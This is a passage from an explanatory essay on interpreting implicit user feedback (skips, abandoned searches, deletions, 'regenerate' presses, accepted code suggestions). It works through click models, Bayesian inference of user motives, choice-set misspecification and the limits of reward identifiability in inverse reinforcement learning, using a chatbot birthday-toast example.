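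A designer also cannot borrow a typical skip rate from another service. In *An Analysis of the Evolution of Music Listening Data*, Shashaani, Seshadri and Knees (2025) compared public datasets and found that users skipped about 66% of tracks in a 2018 Spotify dataset, but at most 6.1% in any year of a large dataset from Last.fm, which records what people listen to. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. The researchers inferred a skip on Last.fm when the next track followed within 30 seconds, whereas Spotify supplied its own labels. They argue that anyone who uses such data should first find out what the listeners were trying to do and how the dataset was created.

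### Leaving without a word

Search engines used to count a search without a click as a failure. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that a user may also leave without clicking because the answer is already on the results page. They called this good abandonment. Someone who searches for the weather in New York and sees the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click.

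The researchers, who worked at Google, took samples of abandoned searches from the autumn of 2008. A search counted as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. For each one, they judged from the query alone whether an ideal results page could have answered it. This gave an upper limit on good abandonment:

| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
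| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

They then looked at the pages Google had returned. Some didn't contain the answer, such as for a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York City. These cases made up roughly 8% to 15% of abandoned searches in each of the six samples. Excluding them still leaves about 40% or more of abandoned mobile searches in the United States where the page clearly or possibly answered the question.

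These figures describe the search engine as it was in 2008, and the researchers had to guess what each person wanted because they couldn't ask. *Leaving So Soon?* asked people directly and found that satisfaction was a common reason for leaving, but that one in five cases had nothing to do with satisfaction. The list of motives for leaving therefore needs an entry for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. The newer *Does visual attention help?* describes good abandonment as common in mobile search, so the motive persisted after 2008.

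The share of users who leave satisfied also depends on what counts as leaving. In *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search*, Abualsaud studied people who leave a results page because they are dissatisfied with it, and who often rephrase their query to get better results. Li and colleagues' 2008 sample would have excluded anyone who rephrased, because it contained only people who didn't search again within a day. A designer who applied their percentages to every search without a click would overestimate how many users left satisfied.

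Closing a chat is also ambiguous. A chatbot's reply is usually the answer itself, with nothing to click on, so many successful conversations end when the user leaves without responding. This fits the low failure rate that people reported in *MonitrLLM* for single-exchange conversations. But a user who closes the chat about the birthday toast may have copied the toast into a card, given up and decided to write it alone, or left to ask the friend's sister for a better story before returning the next day.

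In *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement*, Wu (2026) acknowledges that leaving a session is ambiguous. But the paper's system, which builds a written profile of each user from their conversations, ignores this ambiguity when it instructs a language model to record abandoned sessions as signs that it misjudged the user in the previous turn.

### Deleting

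Deleting a post does not always mean that the writer rejects the content, even though it is a deliberate step. Some people delete a post because they regret what they wrote. Others want to correct a typo, and they still stand by the content and will often post it again. Still others are tidying up their history, which may have nothing to do with how good the post was. Deleting an e-mail often means the message has served its purpose, since people delete messages they have dealt with.

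In *Tweets are forever*, Almuhimedi, Wilson and colleagues (2013) collected 1.6 million deleted tweets from 292,000 Twitter users in a single week. They compared these with tweets that stayed up and found several differences, including the software people had used to post them and the tweets' role in conversations. A comparison like this can help predict which tweets people will delete, but it is less useful for finding out why, because people can delete tweets posted from the same phone for different reasons, such as regret or a spelling mistake.

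Some deletions serve purposes that an ordinary list of motives would miss. In *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions*, Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues (2022) analysed more than a billion deletions by over 11 million accounts and found that some accounts deleted tweets in bulk to get round Twitter's limit of 2,400 tweets a day.

Users may also delete a toast for different reasons. One may delete the draft because it was bad, or because a better one has replaced it. Another may delete the whole chat because the friend being toasted uses the same computer and mustn't see the toast before the party. A system that treats deletion as rejection would infer that this second user disliked the toast, when they liked it and wanted to keep it a surprise.

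### Asking again

Research on related actions suggests a sixth explanation for pressing "regenerate", which is that people sometimes ask again because they don't yet know what they want. Wu makes this point about users who rephrase a question. They may be dissatisfied with the answer, or they may be refining their own thinking.

Programmers may have different motives for asking a coding assistant for another suggestion. The version of Copilot that Mozannar and colleagues studied let programmers flip through up to three suggestions with a keyboard shortcut. Mozannar and colleagues cite Barke and colleagues, who found that people use Copilot in two ways. In "acceleration mode" programmers know what they want to write and use Copilot to write it faster, whereas in "exploration mode" they are unsure what code to write and use Copilot to find out. A programmer who asks for another suggestion in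 acceleration mode is probably unhappy with the current one, but a programmer in exploration mode may just want to see other options.

A user may also ask for a second toast because they can't tell whether a sixtieth birthday calls for a funny toast or a solemn one until they have read both. This motive differs from wanting a spare version to compare, because the user has no settled preference yet. If the first toast was solemn, it may have helped by showing the user what they didn't want, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the reply had failed or to record a lasting dislike of solemn toasts.

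### Accepting

Programmers often accept code before they have judged it, so acceptance is harder to interpret than it seems. Copilot displays its suggestions in a single colour, and Mozannar and colleagues explain that some programmers accept one just to read it with the usual colour highlighting, which makes code easier to follow. When Copilot offers one line at a time, programmers may accept several lines in a row and then evaluate them together. The researchers' list includes "deferring thought for later", which means accepting a suggestion without fully checking it and planning to check it afterwards, and a separate entry for editing the last accepted suggestion.

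The log records when a programmer accepts a Copilot suggestion, but much of the checking and rewriting comes later. When Mozannar and colleagues used the programmers' own labels, they estimated that people spent nearly twice as much time dealing with suggestions as existing measures showed.

Rejections are also unclear, because Copilot records one whenever the programmer types something different from the suggestion, even if the programmer never looked at it. A follow-up study, *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), adds that a rejected suggestion may still have been useful, for example by reminding the programmer of the right function to use.

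The follow-up study also tested how much the programmer's state of mind matters. Using the sessions that the 21 programmers had labelled, the researchers trained a model to predict acceptance from the code, the suggestion and other logged information. It was right 62% of the time, while a second model that also had the programmers' labels was right 84% of the time. Part of this gain probably comes from the label "deferring thought for later", which by definition applies to suggestions that the programmer accepts. Still, the result supports the researchers' conclusion that acceptance may depend on more than the code and the suggestion.

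People may also accept a suggestion because it is too short to be wrong. The researchers took correct solutions to 164 programming problems and used a model trained on real acceptances to choose how much of each solution to display. When the programmer had already written at least one line, the model selected a fragment from the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 of the problems, and only the first token (a word or piece of a word) for at least 40 of them. A programmer has little reason to refuse a correct first word, but it saves hardly any work.

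Chatbot users have their own forms of acceptance, such as copying a reply. A user might copy the toast to read it out at the party, to rewrite it in a word processor, or to paste it into another chatbot and ask for something better. The table below lists the main motives for each of the five actions, including many that are not judgments of the result.

| Action | Motive | What it implies about the result |
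|---|---|---|
| Skip | Dislikes the song | Poor choice for this listener |
| | Has heard it too often, or just heard it elsewhere | Good song, played too soon |
| | Wants something else for the moment | Possibly a good song at the wrong time |
| | Is browsing or looking for a particular track | Little or nothing |
| | Has heard enough by the fade-out | Probably a good choice |
| Leave | Got the answer | Success |
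| | Gave up | Failure |
| | Was interrupted, or plans to return | Nothing yet |
| Delete | Wants to correct a typo | Sound content with a small flaw |
| | Regrets the content | The writer now rejects it |
| | Is tidying up or protecting their privacy | Nothing about its quality |
| Regenerate | The reply missed the request | Failure |
| | The style was wrong | Usable content in the wrong form |
| | Wants to compare versions | Possibly a good reply |
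| | Is working out what they want | Possibly a useful step |
| | The reply failed to display | A technical fault, nothing about the text |
| | Pressed by accident or out of curiosity | Nothing |
| Accept | Approves of the suggestion | Success, as far as the user can tell |
| | Wants to read or test it first | Nothing yet |
| | Plans to rewrite it | Partly useful |

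## Calculating how likely each motive is

Bayes' rule calculates how likely each motive is, given the action, by combining the motive's prior (how common it is before the action) with the likelihood of the action given that motive. Estimating the likelihood in parts helps, because users can only react to what they noticed and choose among the actions they thought of. Search engine researchers have mostly studied what people notice, while robotics researchers have mostly studied what people could have done instead.

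### What the user noticed

People click on the top search result far more often than on the eighth. The top result may be better, or they may never have looked at the eighth. To separate these explanations, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of 34 Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, and got usable recordings from 29 of them. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, but their first click was much more often on the top one. They paid much less attention to results below the sixth, which they usually had to scroll to see.

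A second study, with 22 students, tested whether people click on the top result because it is better. The researchers swapped Google's top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others, and none of the students suspected it. Separate judges compared how promising the results looked. In Google's normal order, there were seven cases where a student clicked on just one of the top two results and the judges preferred the second, and in five of them the student clicked on the first. With the top two swapped, students clicked on the first in 10 of 17 such cases. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, because people seem to rely on the search engine to put the best result first. The samples are small, but if order had no influence, most of these clicks should have gone to the result the judges preferred.

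Clicks also depended on the other results. Students who saw the reversed list clicked on results that the judges considered worse, with an average relevance rank of 3.27, compared with 2.67 for the other students. A click therefore shows that a result looked better than the alternatives, which may all have been poor.

The researchers concluded that clicks are better evidence about which of two results is preferable than about whether either is good. Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 5. People mostly read from the top, so this user probably saw results 2 and 4 and decided against them. The researchers use a rule called "Click > Skip Above" to infer that result 3 is better than 2, and that 5 is better than both 2 and 4. They infer nothing about results 6 and 7, which the user may not have seen.

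In the first study, these inferences matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time. Guessing would have matched 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. The rule did about as well in the second study, even when the list was reversed. It was slightly less accurate, at 78.2%, when the judges rated the web pages instead of their short descriptions on the results page.

Another rule infers that a clicked result is better than the one just below it if the user didn't click the lower one. It was 84.1% accurate in the first study, but Google's order was already fairly good, so the rule would have been 62.4% accurate even for a user who always clicked the top result without reading anything. When the researchers reversed the list, the rule's accuracy was only 70%.

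### Correcting for what people don't see

Search companies can also estimate how appealing each result is by itself. A standard method is the position-based click model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, describe as still important because it is both simple and effective. It treats a click as requiring two things:

chance of a click = chance that the user looks at that position × chance that the result appeals to a user who looks

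Dividing the click rate by the viewing rate gives the appeal. For example, with illustrative numbers:

| Rank | Users who click | Users who look | Appeal to those who look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 90% | 10% |
| 8 | 3% | 15% | 20% |

The top result gets three times as many clicks as the eighth, but the eighth is twice as appealing. A search engine that ranked results by clicks alone would keep the better result near the bottom of the page, where few people would find it.

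Logs don't show where users looked, so the company has to estimate the viewing rates, which it can do by showing the same result in different positions. If 9% of users clicked the top result in the table when it was at rank 1, but only 1.5% did when it was at rank 8, then people look at rank 8 one sixth as often as rank 1. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, explain that a company may not need to shuffle results, because the same result often appears at different ranks when the company tests several versions of its ranking program.

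This method gives only the ratio between viewing rates. If people looked at both positions half as often as the company thinks, and each result had twice the appeal, the clicks would be the same. The company can still conclude that the eighth result is better, but it can't tell from the clicks how good either one is. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis note that many combinations of values can usually explain the same clicks equally well. They trained a model that gives a probability distribution for each value instead of a single estimate, so a developer can see which estimates are uncertain. They accept that these distributions are only a rough guide to uncertainty.

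Viewing rates also differ between people. According to *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), methods of this kind apply average rates to everyone's clicks. If the average user looks at rank 8 15% of the time, a common correction counts each click there as 1/0.15, or nearly seven clicks. But a click from someone who looks there twice as often should count as only about three.

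Rank has also become a less reliable guide to what people see, because results pages are no longer plain lists. Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded 47 people as they chose products on 2,776 Google pages. Edmonds (2026), in *AllSERP*, worked out which parts of those pages people looked at. They looked at the row of product advertisements at the top 99.7% of the time it appeared, partly because it is large and always visible without scrolling, but it received only about 10% of the clicks. They looked at 44% of the boxes headed "People Also Ask" but clicked on them twice in the whole dataset. Since 2024, many Google pages have also begun with an AI-written summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) cites earlier findings that such features can capture users' attention and reduce clicks. A company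 that used viewing rates from 2005 today would get the wrong answers.

Correcting for position is right in principle, but the practical benefits are less certain. Hager and colleagues tested several corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu, whose full dataset covers 1.2 billion search sessions. They found clear signs that users favoured the top positions, and the corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks. But they didn't consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts. This shows that a model can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at identifying good results. It doesn't prove that the corrections failed, because the experts may have wanted different things from users.

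Similarly, a chatbot user who presses "regenerate" while reading the first of the toast's four paragraphs has rejected the opening, or perhaps the length, but hasn't judged the joke at the end.

### What the user could have done

An action is also evidence about the alternatives the person turned down. Keeping a toast means little if the user has no other replies left, and more if they could have had another right away. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) turned this idea into a general method for robots that learn what people want, within inverse reinforcement learning and related fields. The method treats almost any human action as a choice and interprets it using a choice set, which contains the options the person had in mind, and a grounding function, which maps each option to the outcome it would lead to.

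The method then assumes that people usually, but not always, choose options with better outcomes:

probability of choosing c = exp(β × R(c)) / sum of exp(β × R(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set

Here R(c) is the expected reward of option c, meaning the average value to the person of its possible outcomes. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.72, to the given power. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a user can keep a toast or press "regenerate", and pressing is worth 1 more to them. If β is 0, they choose at random and press 50% of the time. If β is 1, they press 73% of the time, and if β is 5, over 99%.

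The robot uses the likelihood from this formula in Bayes' rule, which it applies to possible reward functions instead of a list of motives.

The method is easiest to apply when a person compares two things. If a robot shows someone two routes across a room and asks which is better, the choice set is the two routes, and each option is its own outcome. If the person chooses the route that avoids the rug, reward functions that penalize walking on the rug become more probable.

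When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm away from a laptop, the choice set is every push the person could have given, including no push. A push isn't an outcome, so the grounding function converts it into one by smoothly bending the arm's planned path to pass through the point the person pushed it to. The robot can then infer that the person prefers this path to the paths that other pushes would have produced.

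When a person switches a robot off, the choice set has only two options. Switching the robot off keeps it where it is for the rest of the task, and leaving it alone lets it carry on as planned. The robot should conclude that standing still was better than what it was about to do, and avoid similar plans in future.

Jeon and colleagues also cover praise and punishment, citing studies showing that people judge a robot against their expectations. A punishment therefore means that the person expected better, though the behaviour may not have been bad. A thumbs-down for a chatbot might work the same way. A user who has come to expect excellent toasts may give a thumbs-down to one that would have delighted a newcomer.

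The method doesn't fit every kind of feedback, as its authors acknowledge, but it can be applied to "regenerate". The user's options include keeping the toast, pressing the button, typing a request and leaving. The result of pressing depends on the app. Suppose, for illustration, that the chatbot is equally likely to write toasts worth 2, 5 or 8 to the user, who now has one worth 5. If pressing deletes the old toast, the new one is worth 5 on average, so the user gains nothing. If the app keeps both versions, the user can choose the better one, which is worth 6 on average. They should press if the extra 1 is worth the wait, even though nothing is wrong with the toast. A user whose toast is worth 2 gains 3 on average from pressing in either app. A press is therefore stronger evidence of a poor toast in an app that deletes the old one. If OpenAI restored the control for flipping between versions,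 as one forum user asked, a press would be weaker evidence of a poor toast.

Jeon and colleagues point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. Switching a robot off instead of correcting it suggests that a correction wouldn't have been enough. Similarly, pressing "regenerate" instead of typing "shorter, please" suggests that length wasn't the problem, but only if typing occurred to the user.

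### When the system assumes the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give an example of this mistake. A shop sells two packets of peanuts, and the cheaper one contains more nuts. A shopper notices only the expensive packet, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes both packets were compared will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

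The toast shows how large the error can be. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose half of the users want a shorter toast and half want a second version to compare. For those who want it shorter, keeping the toast is worth 0, pressing the button is worth 1 because the next one might happen to be shorter, and typing a request is worth 3. For those who want a second version, pressing is worth 3 and typing is worth 1. With β set to 1, the formula gives these chances of pressing:

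| What the user wants | If they think of typing | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A shorter toast | 11% | 73% |
| A second version | 84% | 95% |

After a press, the chance that the user wants a shorter toast is 12% if users think of typing and 43% if they don't. A system that wrongly assumes everyone considers typing will miss most complaints about length, and the affected users will probably be those who know the product least.

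Freedman and colleagues tested which mistakes about a person's options do the most harm by simulating a robot that learns from the person's route across a grid containing lava. They varied the options the person considered and the options the robot assumed the person considered, then measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one whose assumption was correct. A negative loss means the mistaken robot did better, which can happen if the error pushes its estimate towards the truth.

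| Options the robot assumed | Did the person consider the best option? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | 0.00 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other. If the person would choose the same option from either set, and the two mistakes are equally likely, the average loss is provably zero. The typical loss was zero in every row because the robot usually chose an equally good route despite its mistake.

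The last row is much worse than the others because the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person thinks of only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the slightly better one. The robot's list omits the other bad route but includes several short, safe ones. The robot assumes the person turned those down, and concludes that the person prefers long routes through lava. This can't happen when the robot's list includes everything the person considered, because the list then contains at least one option worse than the one the person chose. The average of 2.06 comes mostly from a few extreme cases. One had a loss of 24.7, which is about half the total if each row has 24 cases, as the paper's charts suggest.

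The researchers advise designers to assume too many options rather than too few. This makes sense as protection against the worst errors, but assuming too many can also lead to wrong conclusions, as it did with the peanut shopper and the user who never thinks of typing. In another of the researchers' tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since people tend to think that a goal is where you stop. The robot also considered one that didn't, and this small error led to a loss of 0.67. The grids were simple and most of the choice sets were random, so we can't infer much about chatbots from the size of the losses. A designer would do better to find out which options users know about.

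Some errors are easy to detect. If a person does something that wasn't on the robot's list, the robot's model must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it switch to a safe default.

### Five explanations for the birthday toast

We can now calculate how likely each motive is when a press of "regenerate" has more than two possible motives. After sending a request, the user may think the reply missed the request, dislike its style, want another version, see no reply because of a fault, or be satisfied. We count users who don't yet know what they want as wanting another version. Satisfied users press "regenerate" only by accident or out of curiosity.

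The chances of pressing in the table below are illustrative, but they are based on the options users have. Among people who can read the reply, those who want another version press most often, because the button gives them one. People who dislike the style press less often, since typing "less formal, please" is more likely to work. When the reply doesn't appear, most people press, as OpenAI's help page tells them to.

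The table compares the toast with a factual question, such as which year a film came out. The priors are also illustrative. They differ because few people want several versions of a date.

| State of the user | Chance of pressing | Toast: before press | Toast: after press | Fact: before press | Fact: after press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply missed the request | 30% | 10% | 17.5% | 15% | 45.0% |
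| Style was wrong | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | 10% | 20.0% |
| Wants another version | 60% | 15% | 52.4% | 2% | 12.0% |
| Reply didn't display | 80% | 2% | 9.3% | 2% | 16.0% |
| Content | 1% | 58% | 3.4% | 71% | 7.1% |

For the toast, multiplying each prior by the chance of pressing gives 0.030, 0.030, 0.090, 0.016 and 0.0058. These add up to 0.1718, so about 17% of users press. Dividing each product by this total gives the probability of each motive after the press. The user most likely wants another version (52%), and there is about a 35% chance that the reply was at fault, in content or style.

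For the factual question, the same calculation gives a 65% chance that the reply was at fault. Both replies had a 25% chance of being at fault before the press, and the button and the users' habits are the same. The only difference is that fewer people had some other reason to press after the factual answer, so a press is fairly strong evidence against that answer and weak evidence against the toast.

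This example shows how badly a rule like Chai's, which counts every press against the reply, can do. Out of 1,000 toasts, 250 are faulty. Users regenerate 172 toasts, of which only 60 are faulty, so the rule wrongly marks 112 as bad. It also wrongly marks as good the 190 faulty toasts that users didn't regenerate. That is 302 wrong labels, compared with 250 if every toast were labelled good. The presses still contain some information, since 35% of the regenerated toasts are faulty compared with 23% of the others, but labelling each toast good or bad greatly overstates how much.

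The result is sensitive to numbers that a designer may not know. If people who want another version press 30% of the time instead of 60%, the chance that the toast was at fault rises from 35% to 47%. If only 5% of users want another version instead of 15%, and the other 10% are content, the chance rises to 53%. If content users press 5% of the time instead of 1%, it falls to 31%. There are so many content users that this last change raises their share of the presses from 3% to 15%.

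A company could take its priors from an existing system, but these can be biased too. *Bsmooth* (Gonçalves and Jagadish, 2016) describes a search program for a film database that had to decide what "tom hanks" meant. The program gave a 28% chance that it was a character's name and a 23% chance that it was a person's. The database stored people as "Hanks, Tom" but characters as "Tom Hanks", so the query matched the format of characters' names more closely. In a test with ten paid participants, eight chose the person. The paper's method gives more weight to users' choices when users agree and more to the program's scores when they don't. That works for a film star's name, which means the same thing to nearly everyone, but people who press "regenerate" don't tell the system which motive they had.

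### When the model of the user is wrong

Even if the designer lists the right motives and options, people may not behave as the formula predicts. It assumes that their mistakes are random, but real mistakes follow patterns. For example, people give too much weight to what happens soon. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a program's inferences became much worse when it assumed random mistakes but the person made systematic ones, both in randomly generated tasks and in a simulated driving task. The inferences were often much better if the program accounted for the right kind of mistake, even if it had the size wrong. A chatbot company might therefore benefit from knowing that users are impatient, even without measuring how impatient they are.

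Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward when the person can choose from a continuous range of actions. But the proof relies on an unnatural case, in which the person differs from the model only at the exact actions that the program observed. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

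They also proved a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the model and the person's behaviour

The gap is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and c is larger when behaviour changes more sharply with the reward. When this result holds, halving the gap halves the largest possible average error, so a more accurate model of people lowers the limit on that error.

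The result requires strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets even better. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but also gave a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

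Pressing "regenerate" may not satisfy the guarantee's condition either. People press it when a toast is bad, and less often when the toast is adequate. But some may press it more often again when the toast is excellent, to see whether the chatbot can write another as good. In that case the guarantee doesn't apply, and a small error in the model could matter more than usual.

The experiments supported the encouraging result. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident in a grid world and people who misjudged the physics of landing a spacecraft in a video game. They also collected landings from ten real players, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the program's model became more like the real players, its estimate of where they were trying to land improved steadily. However, the researchers improved the model by mixing in more of the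 players' recorded behaviour, so each version was closer to how they really played by design. Designers who have to guess how people behave can't count on such steady progress. The theory also assumes that enough data would identify one reward function, which is often false.

### Users who are trying to teach

People sometimes act to influence what a system learns, like the social media users who skip videos they enjoy to get a more varied feed. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares a "literal" person, who does what they want, with a "pedagogic" one, who chooses actions that teach a robot.

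Suppose a robot watches someone walk to a door and has to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it's fine. The robot sees the person use the pavement. If both possibilities were equally likely at first, a robot that assumes the person is literal puts the chance that grass is allowed at one in three. A robot that assumes the person is a teacher concludes that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong a conclusion if the person was literal.

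Milli and Dragan proved that when the person and the robot want the same result, mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. A robot that assumes the person is literal does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person, because a teacher chooses actions to inform such a robot. And no robot does better with a literal person than one that assumes the person is literal.

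Data from 60 people supported this. Each person moved through a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points, and half knew that a learner would watch them. The robot that assumed a literal person did slightly better than the robot that assumed teaching, even with people who were trying to teach, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. In simulations, this inconsistency reduced the accuracy of the robot that assumed teaching to 90%, which explained only part of its poor performance with real people.

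This suggests that a recommender should usually treat a skip as a sign that the user wants fewer videos like that one. People who skip videos to shape their feed rely on this interpretation, and skipping would stop working for them if the system tried to discount skips made for that purpose.

Milli and Dragan also found that a more accurate model of the teachers' behaviour didn't improve the robot's inferences. They proved that a model that predicts actions better can be worse at inferring the reasons for them. Their proof uses nine observations, which we can recast as nine users' responses to the toast. Of the three users who dislike it, two type a complaint and one presses "regenerate". Of the six who want another version, two press "regenerate" and four type "another one, please".

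A designer who doesn't know how common the motives are assumes that they are equally common, when in fact twice as many users want another version as dislike the toast. A model that correctly predicts that a third of each group presses the button then gives a press a 50% chance of coming from dislike. The correct figure is one in three, since only one of the three presses came from a user who disliked the toast. Another model wrongly predicts that two thirds of those who want another version press, but it gives the correct figure because its error cancels the designer's error about how common the motives are. If the designer corrected the priors, the accurate model would also give one in three. But a company that tested its models only on how well they predict presses would choose the accurate one without noticing that the priors were wrong.

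## What behaviour alone cannot settle

A company might not know what its users want even if it listed every motive correctly, knew which options they had in mind, and recorded their button presses indefinitely. Identifiability is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one explanation. Bayes' rule compares explanations by how well they predict an action, so it can't separate two explanations that predict exactly the same actions.

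*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof that logs alone cannot always reveal a user's preference. It considers two worlds that produce identical logs, although the user would prefer a short toast in one and a long toast in the other. A program given only the logs must choose "short" equally often in both worlds. If it is right 70% of the time in the first, it is right at most 30% of the time in the second. Any such program will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds, and more logs of the same kind won't help. A reliable statement from the user, an experiment or a justified assumption can still distinguish the two worlds.

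### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

A large set of reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which presented the first algorithms of this kind. In the extreme case, the reward is zero for everything, so every action is optimal, whether the user keeps a response or presses "regenerate". Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but they called it a heuristic, and the data do not show that the reward function with the widest margin is the true one.

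Less absurd rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. In this illustrative example, a user's first draft is dull, and pressing "regenerate" once would produce a good one:

| Event | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| The first draft arrives | 0 | 5 |
| The user presses "regenerate" | −1 | −1 |
| The user keeps a dull toast | 4 | −1 |
| The user keeps a good toast | 10 | 5 |
| The user leaves with nothing | 0 | −5 |

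Under either reward, keeping the dull draft is worth 4 in total, pressing and keeping the good one is worth 9, and leaving at once is worth 0, so the user presses. Only reward B implies that the user enjoys receiving a draft and hates leaving without a toast. But every possible visit has the same total under both rewards, so no record of visits can show which one the user has.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of data would fail to reveal, even in unlimited amounts. The main ones are:

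| Change to the reward function | Data that can't reveal it | Data that can |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything by the same positive number | Choices by someone who always picks the best option | Choices by someone who makes mistakes in a known way |
| Make inferior options better or worse, while keeping them inferior | Choices by someone who always picks the best option | Choices by someone who makes mistakes in a known way |
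| Give reward early and take it back later, as in B (potential shaping) | Any record of actions in one setting | Comparisons between parts of a visit |
| Move reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average (S′-redistribution) | Any record of actions in one setting | Comparisons between those results |
| Change the reward for something that can't happen | Any data from that setting | Data from a setting where it can happen |

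Mistakes show how strong a preference is. Someone who always picks the better of two toasts reveals only which one they prefer, but if they pick the one they like less 45% of the time, they probably find the two almost equal. Skalse and colleagues found that comparisons with mistakes can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, provided that the data are unlimited and the mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. *Human irrationality* describes a related case, in which rewards of different sizes lie close to a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns nothing about them, whereas an over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward and so reveals which one it is.

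Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices have the same problem, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes how each field gets a single answer by adding a normalization, a rule that fixes part of the reward function in advance. Such a rule makes the calculation possible but is no evidence that the answer is correct.

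### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. By this test, the ambiguity between A and B is harmless for a chatbot deciding what to write, because potential shaping never changes which behaviour is best. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24% on a measure of route quality. The inferred rewards only had to favour the same routes as the true ones.

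Different reward estimates can fit the same behaviour equally well, which can mislead someone who reads the numbers as a description of what people like. Li and de Rijke (2017), in *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to 4,694 visits to an archaeological museum and estimated separate rewards for adults and children. The topic "death" had a weight of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which they explained by children's curiosity about scary things. But their model has no action for leaving the museum, so adding the same amount to every topic's weight wouldn't change its predictions. The children's weights were higher for seven of the eight topics. Subtracting each group's average topic weight shrinks the gap for "death" from 0.51 to 0.15, which is much weaker support for the explanation.

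Moving reward between the possible results of an action is more dangerous, because it can change what the system should do. Suppose a user has one press left and must accept whatever toast it produces. The current toast is worth 4 to them, and the next is equally likely to be funny or solemn. Pressing is worth 5 on average whether they value a funny toast at 8 and a solemn one at 2, or the reverse. The user presses in both cases, so no one can tell from the log which kind of toast they were hoping for.

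Now the company releases a new model that writes funny toasts 90% of the time. In this illustration, pressing is worth 7.4 to the user who likes funny toasts and 2.6 to the one who likes solemn ones. The release helps only the first user and hurts the second, but no one could have predicted from the old logs which user would benefit. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when a new setting works differently from the old one, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can assign almost any value to an action. The proof applies to reward functions that depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself.

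The new release also makes it possible to tell the two users apart, since the first will keep pressing and the second will stop. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that observing behaviour under the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity, if people's choices are partly random in a known way. A company that changes its product often may therefore learn more about its users' tastes than one with a longer record of a single version, as long as those tastes stay the same.

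### People whose actions may not serve their wants

All of this assumes that people's actions roughly serve their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They model a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the person's way of turning wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

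Their first result is that any reward function can fit the observed behaviour. This is because, for any reward function, we can imagine a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour.

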